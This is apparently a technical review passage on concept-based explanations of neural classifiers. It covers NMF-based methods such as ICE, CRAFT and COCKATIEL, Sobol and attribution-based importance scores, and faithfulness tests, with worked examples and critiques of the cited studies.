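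Concept 1 has by far the strongest effect on the output, but concept 2 has the higher ConceptSHAP score. Yeh's group suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews that concept 1 would miss. If so, both numbers are correct but measure different things. A concept's ConceptSHAP score depends on how much it contributes to correct predictions, so a concept with a strong effect on the output gains little from reviews that the other concepts are enough to classify correctly.

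## Factorising activations into parts that add up (2020 to 2023)

K-means allows only one concept per patch. From 2020 on, researchers instead wrote each activation as a sum of several concept vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out that clustering is a restricted version of the same idea. In k-means, one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so every activation in a cluster is reconstructed as the cluster's centre.

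This restriction loses information about strength as well as mixtures. The activations (1, 0) for a faint patch of grass and (4, 0) for a strong one point in the same direction, but k-means may put them into separate clusters. If coefficients can take other values, a single grass vector can represent both.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Most of these methods used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Suppose we cut some photographs into $n$ patches and write their activations into a table $A$, with one row per patch and one column for each of the layer's $p$ units. NMF looks for a table $W$, whose $r$ columns are the concept vectors $w_1, \dots, w_r$, and a table $U$ of coefficients that solve

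$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|A - UW^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2 .$$

The squared norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries, so NMF minimises the total squared reconstruction error. The reconstruction of patch $i$ is $\sum_j U_{ij} w_j$. The researcher chooses the number of concepts $r$, which is much smaller than $n$ or $p$. The activations must also be non-negative, because sums of non-negative vectors cannot reproduce negative numbers. Many image classifiers meet this condition because their layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

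NMF tends to find parts because it bans negative numbers. For example, suppose three patches have activations (4, 0) for pure grass, (0, 3) for a pure dog's head and (3, 2) for a mixture. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) rebuild the mixture as well as grass (1, 0) and head (0, 1). But they can rebuild the pure head only by subtraction, as three times (1, 1) minus three times (1, 0), which NMF does not allow. Apart from their order and length, grass and head are the only two non-negative vectors that rebuild all three patches exactly without subtraction.

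Principal component analysis (PCA) allows subtraction. If we give it only the two pure patches, it returns their average, (2, 1.5), and the direction (0.8, −0.6), which means "more grass and less head". The grass patch is then the average plus 2.5 times this direction, and the head in the average cancels out. The reconstruction is perfect, but no patch shows "grass minus head". In NMF, whatever a vector adds remains in the result, so a vector that contains some head can't be used to rebuild a patch without one.

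This argument depends on some patches showing only grass and others only a head. If the data contained only the mixtures (3, 2) and (2, 3), those two vectors would reconstruct it exactly, just as the grass and head vectors would. Small image regions help because they are more likely to show only one thing.

Finding the best $U$ and $W$ together is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always succeeds. But if we hold one table fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, which has no false minima. The usual approach is to alternate between the two. Suppose we start from the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the three-patch example:

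1. With the vectors fixed, we fit the coefficients. The grass patch gets 4 and 0, and the mixture gets 1 and 2, both without error. For the head patch, the best permitted coefficients are 0 and 1.5, which give (1.5, 1.5) and a squared error of 4.5.
2. With the coefficients fixed, we fit the vectors. They become roughly (1.04, 0) and (0.63, 1.36), and the total squared error falls to about 2.8.
3. We fit the coefficients again, which reduces the error to about 1.6, and continue in the same way.

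The second vector loses more of its grass in each round. No step can increase the error, but in larger problems the procedure can stop at a local minimum, where neither step reduces the error even though better tables exist. Different starting points can then lead to different concepts.

### ICE: heatmaps and a way back to the prediction

Zhang's group called their method ICE, for invertible concept-based explanation. It takes photographs of one class and, like the method from Yeh's group, uses the activation at each position instead of segmenting the photographs. The 100,352 numbers after the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 are 2,048 units at each of 49 positions. ICE makes every position of every photograph a row of $A$ and factorises the table. (Zhang's group credit Olah and colleagues with using NMF on such maps in 2018, to display what a network computes.)

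The coefficients of one concept in one photograph form a 7 by 7 map, which ICE enlarges into a heatmap. It rescales the map to between 0 and 1 and highlights the area above 0.5. ICE illustrates each concept with the photographs that have the highest average coefficient for it. For a new photograph, ICE keeps the concept vectors fixed and fits only the coefficients. It doesn't use superpixels or grey filler, which caused most of the complaints about ACE.

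"Invertible" means that the coefficients can be converted back into an approximate activation by multiplying them by the concept vectors. The upper layers $g$ then turn this activation into a prediction. The inversion is not exact, because the reconstruction error is lost. Zhang's group measured fidelity in two ways, as the share of photographs for which the original and rebuilt activations lead to the same class, and as the relative error of the logit. Unlike Yeh's completeness score, the share of matching classes captures differences between the two predictions for individual photographs.

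They factorised the activations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and each of the 200 classes in a collection of bird photographs separately, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA had the highest fidelity and k-means the lowest. NMF came close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, classifying with the rebuilt activations reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% for both PCA and NMF.

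### How ICE scores importance

Later papers differ on how ICE scores its concepts. In their 2023 review of extraction methods, Fel, Boutin and colleagues write that it uses the TCAV score, while *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* describes a class-specific weight taken from the classifier. The original ICE paper gives a general rule and a special case, and each description partly matches one of them.

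The general rule borrows the derivative from TCAV. For class $k$ and concept vector $w_j$, ICE averages the sensitivity of the logit over all $N$ activations $a$ from the photographs:

$$I_{j,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(a + \epsilon w_j) - g_k(a - \epsilon w_j)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Unlike a TCAV score, this average accounts for the derivative's size. Zhang's group recommend using the last layer before the classifier, where the network averages the activations over all positions and takes the dot product with a vector of class weights $q_k$. At that layer, $I_{j,k}$ is $w_j \cdot q_k$, which can still rank the concepts, whereas a TCAV score would be either 0 or 1 and could hardly rank them.

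These weights also let ICE explain a single prediction. If grass has an average coefficient of 3 in a photograph and a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.3 to the logit, and a head with a coefficient of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. The contributions of all concepts add up to the logit, apart from a constant and the effect of reconstruction error. At earlier layers the derivative varies from one activation to the next, so a concept that raises the logit in some photographs and lowers it in others could average out to zero.

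### Whether people can recognise the concepts

Zhang's group compared the factorisations by testing 157 people recruited online, divided into nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three methods. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They completed five practice images and then 15 test images. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

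| Network and photographs | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA clearly for all three networks, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. K-means in this experiment clustered positions rather than superpixels, so the result does not directly compare ICE with ACE.

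Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and their descriptions were about equally consistent for all three methods on the ImageNet networks. Their confidence did not reflect how well they understood the concepts. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were right about half as often as people who saw NMF concepts, but reported similar confidence (78.3% against 77.7%).

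PCA therefore ranked first for fidelity but last for recognition. NMF looks like a good compromise, and reconstruction error alone seems a poor basis for choosing a method.

### CRAFT: random crops and recursion

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, kept NMF but changed the activations that go into it. CRAFT starts with images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because leaving those out could hide biases and failures. It cuts random rectangular crops from these images and enlarges them to the input size. The enlarged crops need no filler and resemble the crops now commonly used to train classifiers. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions and factorises the resulting table into 25 concepts.

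Fel and Picard's group object that ICE, which works with positions, treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This seems mistaken, since ICE puts all positions into one table and uses the same concept vectors for all of them. A better argument for crops is that a crop's activation depends only on the crop. The activation at a position in a late layer can depend on a large part of the photograph, so the highlighted area may not show everything that produced it.

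CRAFT also addresses the choice of layer. Near the output, a classifier tends to merge the activations of a class, which helps separate that class from the others but blends concepts that were distinct in earlier layers. If one of the 25 concepts is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it, computes their activations at an earlier layer, and factorises those activations into sub-concepts, which can be split the same way. A person has to decide which concepts need splitting.

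To test the recursion, the group recruited 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and tried to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. The experts succeeded 70.2% of the time with the original concepts and 74.8% with the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be chance. The non-experts succeeded 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, a difference that was just significant. In another task, participants judged whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent. Both groups chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crops in a sub-concept are selected for similarity to a narrower theme, so they should nearly always seem to fit it better than the parent.

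### Total Sobol indices

TCAV's derivative describes a tiny step, and the gradients of large networks are noisy, especially far from the output. Fel and Picard's group therefore estimate importance by changing the coefficients over their whole range. They draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept, called its mask, and multiply the concept's coefficient by it. A mask of 0 removes the concept and a mask of 1 leaves it alone. If $u$ contains the coefficients of one activation, $M$ contains the masks, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, the resulting logit is

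$$Y = g_k\big((u \odot M)\,W^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

The total Sobol index of concept $i$, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis, is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all masks except the one for concept $i$. To calculate the numerator, we fix the other masks, vary $M_i$ alone, and measure the variance of the logit. We then average this variance over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance when all masks vary together. In practice, one can draw a full set of masks, redraw only $M_i$, and record how much the logit changes. Half the average squared change is an estimate of the numerator.

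Suppose the two concepts vary independently. If the logit is $3M_1 + M_2$, their total Sobol indices are their shares of the variance, 9/10 and 1/10. If the logit is $M_1 M_2$ instead, each concept affects it only to the extent that the other is present, and both indices are 4/7. These add up to more than 1 because the variance from the interaction counts towards both. Total Sobol indices therefore give credit for joint effects, as ConceptSHAP does, but their sum is not fixed.

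The index also has weaknesses. It squares the effects, so a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, and it has no sign. If the logit were $-3M_1 + M_2$, the indices would still be 0.9 and 0.1, even though concept 1 would now count against the class. ICE's contributions keep the sign.

In a test on ResNet50V2, the group removed or added concepts in the rebuilt activations one at a time, in order of importance, and recorded the logit. Sorting by Sobol index made the logit change faster than sorting by TCAV score for NMF, PCA and two other factorisations, over five runs of 100,000 images each. The result is sound but not very surprising, because the test removes a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, and the random masks used to estimate the Sobol index vary the same coefficients between zero and their full value.

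### Finding a concept in the image

ICE produces its heatmaps without an extra step, but CRAFT averages over positions, so it has to trace each coefficient back to the pixels. An ordinary attribution method could do this given how the coefficient responds to a small change in the activation. That response is hard to calculate because the coefficients are the solution of a constrained minimisation problem, and no simple formula gives them.

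CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. At the solution, the coefficients satisfy equations called optimality conditions. If the activation changes slightly, the coefficients must change so that these equations still hold, which determines the derivative. In the three-patch example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) approximate the head patch (0, 3) with coefficients 0 and 1.5. Raising the patch's second entry by 0.1 raises the second coefficient by 0.05 and leaves the first at zero. If we ignored the constraint that coefficients can't be negative, the second would rise by 0.1 and the first would fall, so the map would be wrong.

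The paper applies these maps to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet50 classified as a shovel. One map marks the ground as "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels. Another marks the legs of the spacesuit as "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. An ordinary heatmap showed only where the important pixels were.

### Whether CRAFT helps people predict the network

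Fel and Picard's group then tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied five images together with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. The utility score is the participants' average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen only images and predictions, so a score of 1 means the explanations did not help.

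The study used three classification tasks. The network that separated huskies from wolves had a bias for participants to discover, the one that classified leaves used features that are hard for a layperson to identify, and the one that separated kit foxes from red foxes made errors that are difficult to understand. After exclusions, the tasks had 84, 87 and 79 participants, respectively.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
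|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT explanations predicted the network's output correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. This is the best evidence from the period that discovered concepts can be useful. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmap. For foxes, people with concept explanations did worse than people with none. The CRAFT paper lists new participants only for CRAFT and ACE, so the heatmap figures presumably come from the earlier study that designed the test. If so, small differences between heatmaps and concept methods deserve little weight.

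### Concepts as subspaces

ICE and CRAFT both represent a concept by one direction, while Vielhaben and colleagues' multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) can use several. Suppose grass takes up two directions, and a green lawn has activation (3, 1) while a dry meadow has (1, 3). The single direction (1, 1) reconstructs both as (2, 2). If the class weights are (1, −1), the lawn raises the logit by 2 and the meadow lowers it by 2, but both reconstructions contribute 0. The single coefficient measures how much grass there is but not which kind, and the logit here depends only on the kind. MCD can preserve both the amount and the kind by representing grass with a two-dimensional subspace.

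MCD finds its subspaces in several steps:

1. It expresses each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Other examples of grass can rebuild a grassy patch, so the combinations mostly link activations from the same subspace.
2. It divides the activations into groups according to these links.
3. It applies PCA within each group to get basis vectors, with a rule of thumb for how many to keep.
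4. It collects every direction that no concept covers into a remainder.

Any activation then splits in exactly one way into a part from each concept and a part from the remainder. At the last layer, the dot product of each part with the class weights $q_k$ is the concept's contribution, and all the contributions add up to the logit, apart from a constant. The completeness score for a class is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|q_k^{\perp}|^2}{|q_k|^2},$$

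where $q_k^{\perp}$ is the part of the weights that lies in the remainder. If the weights are (3, 4) and the concepts cover only the first axis, $\eta$ is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. This score takes no account of the data. Weights along a direction in which the activations never vary count as missing, although they make no difference between images.

For ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single perpendicular directions. Vielhaben's group take this as a sign that single directions split one concept into many pieces. But their subspaces had 44 dimensions on average, so the 4.8 concepts used roughly 210 dimensions, more than PCA did. MCD therefore gives fewer but more complicated concepts. Vielhaben's group also label the PCA baseline ICE, although Zhang's group had considered PCA and preferred NMF. The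 comparison shows a drawback of perpendicular directions, but not whether NMF has the same drawback to a similar degree.

The number of concepts needed also depended on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 in a ResNet50 with its original training, but only 0.49 in a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure.

### From images to text

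*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) adapted CRAFT's procedure to text classifiers. It replaced the crops with whole texts, sentences or clauses, and again used NMF and total Sobol indices. To show which words express a concept, COCKATIEL removes one word, recomputes the activation, and measures how far the concept's coefficient falls. This avoids tracing derivatives through the network's attention layers, which are hard to interpret.

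The main network was RoBERTa, a language model that the group trained further to classify reviews. Its activations can be negative, so they added a ReLU inside the final classifier. COCKATIEL is meant to explain an existing network without retraining it, but with this change it explains a slightly modified one.

One experiment used a network trained only to predict whether a beer reviewer's overall rating was above 3 out of 5. In 994 other reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each aspect, Jourdan's group looked for the concept that best matched the marked passages and calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of the concept's highlighted text that people had marked with the share of marked text that the concept highlighted. With 20 concepts, the average score was 47, compared with 40.9 for the best rival, a network designed to produce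 such explanations. The score was 69.4 for appearance but only 32.4 for palate.

These scores are probably too favourable, because the group used the marked passages both to choose the concepts and to score them. The network had no labels for the four aspects, but its activations still separated them to some extent. The experiment does not show that the aspects affected the rating, since the group ignored importance when they chose the concepts.

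On film reviews, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices changed the output faster than removing them in random order. RoBERTa had three important concepts for each class. Those for negative reviews were "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring movie", though the researchers chose these names themselves. An LSTM, an older and simpler kind of network, had only one concept per class, which contained mostly positive or mostly negative words. This fits the expectation that a simpler network makes fewer distinctions.

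### Limits of the approach

NMF requires non-negative activations, but transformers, the usual design for language models, have negative activations in most layers, and adding a ReLU changes the network. A variant called convex NMF later removed this requirement. MCD accepts negative activations, and Vielhaben's group applied it to an image transformer, but its contributions add up to the logit only at the last layer.

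The dictionaries were also small. CRAFT used 25 concepts and COCKATIEL 10 or 20, though nothing suggests that a class involves so few. Recent work has kept to similar sizes. For example, *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which follows CRAFT in using NMF, tries between 6 and 16 concepts. Fel and Picard's group add that NMF needs enough examples of a class and isn't guaranteed to give a unique answer, though their results varied little between runs.

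ICE and CRAFT explain one class at a time, and researchers often examined only a few classes. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), which covers 500 ImageNet classes, notes that earlier work reported on as few as 10. Running CRAFT on every ImageNet class would produce 25,000 concept vectors for a layer with 2,048 units. Grass would probably appear many times, for dogs, sheep and golf balls, and CRAFT doesn't check whether these vectors represent the same concept. A method by Graziani and colleagues, described in AIhub's *Exploring layers in deep learning models* (2023), factorises the activations of the whole training set rather than one class at a time, and it allows negative numbers.

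## Extraction as dictionary learning, importance as attribution (2023, with the bounds of 2026)

By 2023, researchers had several ways to extract concepts, several ways to score their importance, and almost as many tests as methods. Switching from ACE to CRAFT changed all three at once, so it was hard to tell which change helped. Fel and colleagues separated extraction from scoring. They showed that the extraction methods all solve one minimisation problem under different constraints, and that the importance scores are all attribution methods, which usually divide a network's output among the input pixels, applied to concepts instead. Researchers can therefore pair any extraction method with any importance score and test each step on its own.

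### One problem with different constraints

As before, $A$ is a table with one activation per row. Extraction looks for a table $V$, whose columns $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the concept vectors of the dictionary, and a table $U$ of coefficients that solve

$$\min_{U,V} \; \|A - UV^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2 .$$

(For NMF, $V$ is the same as $W$ above.) On its own, this problem has endless solutions, so each method adds a constraint:

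| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| k-means (ACE) | Each activation has one coefficient of 1, and its other coefficients are 0 |
| PCA | The concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | Neither the coefficients nor the concept vectors contain negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the coefficients from the activation, and at most $s$ of them are non-zero |

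Suppose a layer has two units, and three images have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). The class score is twice the first activation minus the second, so the images score 3, 0 and 3.

K-means with two clusters groups the first two activations, with their centre at (1.5, 1.5), and leaves the third alone. The total squared error is only 1, but both images in the first cluster now have a score of 1.5, so k-means removes the one difference between them that matters for the class.

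NMF can return the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), which rebuild all three activations exactly; the third is the sum of the two. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) also satisfy the constraint and rebuild the activations exactly. Unlike the three-patch example, this one has no pure activations that would leave NMF only one answer.

PCA returns the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1. The first activation is 1.5 times (1, 1) plus 0.5 times (1, −1), the second is 1.5 times (1, 1) minus 0.5 times (1, −1), and the third is 3 times (1, 1). This decomposition is also exact, but the second direction mixes signs. Removing the (1, 1) component from the first activation leaves (0.5, −0.5), which a layer that ends in a ReLU can never produce.

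For a sparse autoencoder with three concept vectors, whether "both at once" counts as a separate concept depends on $s$, the number of vectors the researcher allows each activation to use. If each activation may use only one, an exact reconstruction needs a separate vector for (3, 3). If it may use two, (3, 3) can be the sum of the other activations.

The methods are related through their constraints. If the columns of NMF's coefficient table had to be perpendicular, no activation could use two concepts, because the columns contain no negative numbers that could cancel the positive ones. NMF would then be close to k-means. The autoencoder is the most general of the four methods, because a neural network that computes the coefficients can imitate either PCA or k-means. Fel's group tried only a small autoencoder, with ten concepts and no explicit limit on the number of non-zero coefficients.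 It relied on ReLUs to produce zeros.

### Comparing the methods on three networks

With a common formula, Fel's group could compare PCA, k-means and NMF on the same activations. They used the penultimate layer of three image classifiers and ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. (ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training photographs per class, so these were presumably crops.) They measured five properties:

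- **Relative error** is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations.
- **Sparsity** is the share of coefficients that are zero. The text of the paper defines it as the share that are not zero, but the numbers fit only the opposite definition.
- **Stability** measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of 1,000 images. The group paired the concepts from two runs so that the pairs matched as well as possible, then compared the directions within each pair.
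- **FID** compares the rebuilt activations with the originals as two clouds of points. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the points of one cloud to obtain the other. In the example, k-means moved two of the three points by 0.71 each, so its FID is 0.47.
- **The out-of-distribution (OOD) score** measures how far a rebuilt activation lies from the nearest original, and so whether the layer could plausibly have produced it.

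Each cell gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
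| FID (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| OOD score (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

Fel's group conclude that NMF strikes the best balance and use it for the rest of their paper. PCA and k-means were each almost certain to win one of the five rows. PCA has the smallest total squared error of any dictionary of the same size, by a classical theorem. K-means always has the sparsest coefficients because it allows only one per activation, and a sparsity of 0.95 means that there were 20 concepts. NMF comes close to PCA on error and is far more stable than PCA. But k-means is the most stable of the three and at least ties for the best OOD score on every network, so the table alone doesn't show that NMF is best. The better argument for NMF is that people recognised its concepts more easily in the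 tests by Zhang's group.

The errors are also large for every method. If the relative error is a ratio of lengths, even PCA on ResNet50 loses about 29% (0.54²) of the squared length of the activations.

*Beyond Heatmaps* repeated the comparison in 2026 on three networks, using photographs of two kinds of vehicle and images of skin lesions. The stability ranking was the same in every case, with k-means first and PCA last. NMF had the worst or joint worst OOD score on two of the three networks, though by small margins. On the third, DenseNet-201, NMF's error was slightly lower than PCA's (0.58 against 0.59 for the vehicles). The theorem rules this out for total squared error on the fitting data, so the paper must have used a slightly different measure.

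The stability scores need some caution because they compare directions by their cosine, which a shared average activation can raise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8, although they have quite different effects on the class score. Subtracting the average activation, (2, 2), turns them into (0, −1) and (−1, 0), whose cosine is 0. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found the same effect in real networks. Among k-means centres for the image network DINOv2, the average cosine was 0.298 before subtracting the mean and about 0 afterwards. The paper criticises a type of sparse autoencoder, but the same geometry applies to any method whose concept vectors lie near the average activation, which includes k-means and probably NMF. PCA's directions are perpendicular, so their cosines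 are not raised in this way, and part of PCA's apparent instability may come from the measure.

Fel's group left sparse autoencoders out of the table. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that they reconstruct the activations of vision networks better than the classical methods at the same sparsity, but are less stable. When one common type was trained on DINOv2 with different random seeds, the concept vectors matched between runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

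### Importance as attribution

An activation with coefficients $u = (u_1, \dots, u_r)$ has the reconstruction $uV^{\mathsf T}$, which the rest of the network, $g$, maps to the class score $y = g(uV^{\mathsf T})$. This makes $y$ a function of the coefficients, just as the original network is a function of pixels, so any method that attributes an output to pixels can also attribute $y$ to concepts. Fel's group adapted seven attribution methods that were new to concept discovery and compared them with the importance scores already in use.

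The table applies the main ones to the activation (3, 3), which is the sum of the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2), so both coefficients are 1. Raising the first coefficient by 1 adds (2, 1) to the activation and 3 to the class score. Raising the second by 1 adds (1, 2) to the activation and leaves the score unchanged.

| Method | Importance of concept $j$ | Values for (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Slope of $y$ as $u_j$ changes | 3 and 0 |
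| Gradient-input | This slope times $u_j$ | 3 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $u_j$ times the average slope as all coefficients grow from 0 to their actual values | 3 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope after adding small random noise to $u$ | 3 and 0 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the slopes under this noise | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | Drop in $y$ when $u_j$ becomes 0 | 3 and 0 |
| RISE | Average $y$ when concept $j$ stays at full strength and random masks shrink the others | 3 and 1.5 |
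| Total Sobol index | Share of the variance of $y$ under random masks that involves concept $j$ | 1 and 0 |

Saliency is the derivative that TCAV uses, and occlusion is the simplest kind of ablation. Another method, HSIC, switches concepts on and off at random and measures how strongly $y$ depends on whether concept $j$ is present.

The methods agree in this example because the class score is linear and both coefficients are 1. They can disagree even for a linear score if the coefficients differ. Suppose two concepts have slopes of 1 and 2 and coefficients of 5 and 1. They contribute 5 and 2 to the score, so gradient-input and occlusion rank the first concept higher. Saliency uses only the slopes, so it ranks the second higher.

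### Three tests for importance scores

Fel's group adapted three tests from research on pixel attribution. The "C" in their names stands for "concept".

C-Deletion removes an image's concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, by setting their coefficients to 0. It records the score $y$ after each removal and measures the area under the curve of these scores. If the ranking is good, $y$ falls quickly and the area is small.

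C-Insertion starts with all coefficients at 0 and restores the concepts one at a time. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so a large area is better. (The main text of the paper says that the least important concepts come first, but the proof in its appendix starts with the most important, which is the usual order.)

C-μFidelity removes random sets of $m$ concepts instead. For each set, it sums the importance scores of the removed concepts and records how much $y$ fell. The metric is the correlation between these two numbers over many sets, so it tests the size of the scores as well as their order.

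The activation (3, 3) also illustrates deletion, this time with the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first contributes 6 to the class score and the second −3. Removing the first concept and then the second gives scores of 3, −3 and 0. The opposite order gives 3, 6 and 0, so the area under the curve is much larger.

### Why four methods are optimal at the last layer

In most classifiers, the step from the penultimate layer to the logits is linear. Fel's group prove that when this step is linear, gradient-input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE achieve the best possible result on all three tests. Their proof for deletion and insertion uses matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, but a short argument also proves these two results.

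1. **The class score is a sum of contributions.** If the class has the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, then

$$y = uV^{\mathsf T}w + b = b + \sum_{j=1}^r c_j, \qquad c_j = u_j \,(v_j \cdot w).$$

2. **All four methods rank the concepts by $c_j$.** The slope of $y$ with respect to $u_j$ is $v_j \cdot w$, so gradient-input gives $c_j$. The slope is the same everywhere, so averaging it along a path changes nothing and integrated gradients also gives $c_j$. (The paper's appendix gives half of this, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Occlusion removes $c_j$ from the sum, so the drop is $c_j$. RISE keeps $c_j$ and on average halves the other contributions, which gives $b + \tfrac12\sum_i c_i + \tfrac12 c_j$. Everything except the last term is the same for all concepts, so the order is again that of $c_j$.

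3. **This order is the best one for deletion and insertion.** After we remove $n$ concepts, the score is the original $y$ minus their contributions. It is lowest if we have removed the $n$ largest contributions, since swapping any of them for a smaller one would leave a higher score. Removing the concepts from largest to smallest achieves this for every $n$, so the whole curve is as low as it can be. For insertion, the same order makes the curve as high as it can be.

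4. **The correlation is perfect.** Removing a set of concepts lowers $y$ by the sum of their contributions. For the first three methods, the total importance of the set is exactly this sum. For RISE it is half the sum plus a constant, because every set has the same size $m$. The correlation is 1 in both cases, provided that the drops are not all equal.

The other methods have no such guarantee. Saliency can get the order wrong, as the example with slopes 1 and 2 shows, and SmoothGrad is the same as saliency at this layer. VarGrad gives every concept 0 because the slope never varies. The Sobol index has no sign, so two concepts with contributions of 2 and −2 both get 0.5.

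The theorem is correct, but "optimal" here means optimal for a dictionary that is already fixed. The next table shows the contributions to the three class scores for three dictionaries that all rebuild the activations perfectly.

| Concepts | (2, 1), score 3 | (1, 2), score 0 | (3, 3), score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 and −1 | 2 and −2 | 6 and −3 |
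| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 | 3 and 0 |

The importance scores in every row are optimal, but the rows lead to different explanations of the image with activation (1, 2). In the first row, the image contains a single concept that is irrelevant to the class, while in the others it contains two relevant concepts that cancel out. The tests cannot determine which explanation is right. For (3, 3), the deletion curve is lowest with the dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only because this dictionary has a negative contribution that remains after the positive one is deleted.

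### Objections to the deletion tests

Even with a fixed dictionary, setting a coefficient to 0 may not be a good way to remove a concept. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two problems already known from pixel attribution. Setting the coefficient to 0 may not remove the concept completely, or may disturb others. It may also create an activation that no real image produces, where a nonlinear network behaves unpredictably. In the example, setting the coefficient of (2, 1) to 0 turns (3, 3) into (1, 2), which is a real activation. Setting the coefficient of (1, 0) to 0 turns it into (0, 3), which is unlike any real activation.

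Kumar and Ahuja prefer to predict the logits from the explanation. They multiply each coefficient by the importance of its concept, add up the results for each class, and compare the sums with the network's real logits. They checked this measure at the last layer, where the classifier's weight vectors are a perfect explanation, with their directions as concepts and their lengths as importance scores. The error in the predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 for this explanation, 0.862 with random importance scores, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. ICE's fidelity measure gave a perfect result even with random importance scores, because it tests only the reconstruction and doesn't use the scores.

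They then measured seven discovery methods on a ResNet50 object classifier, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, 0.195, followed by the two subspace methods, the version of MCD from Grobrügge's group (0.384) and MCD itself (0.426). ICE had an error of 0.628 and CRAFT 0.878, about as bad as random concepts. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

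This seems too harsh on CRAFT, because a Sobol index is a share of variance and is not meant to be a weight in a sum. The test also applies each class's CRAFT and ICE concepts to images of every class, which Kumar and Ahuja name as a main cause of the errors. The result is still a fair warning against assuming that a list of concepts and importance scores is enough to compute the network's output.

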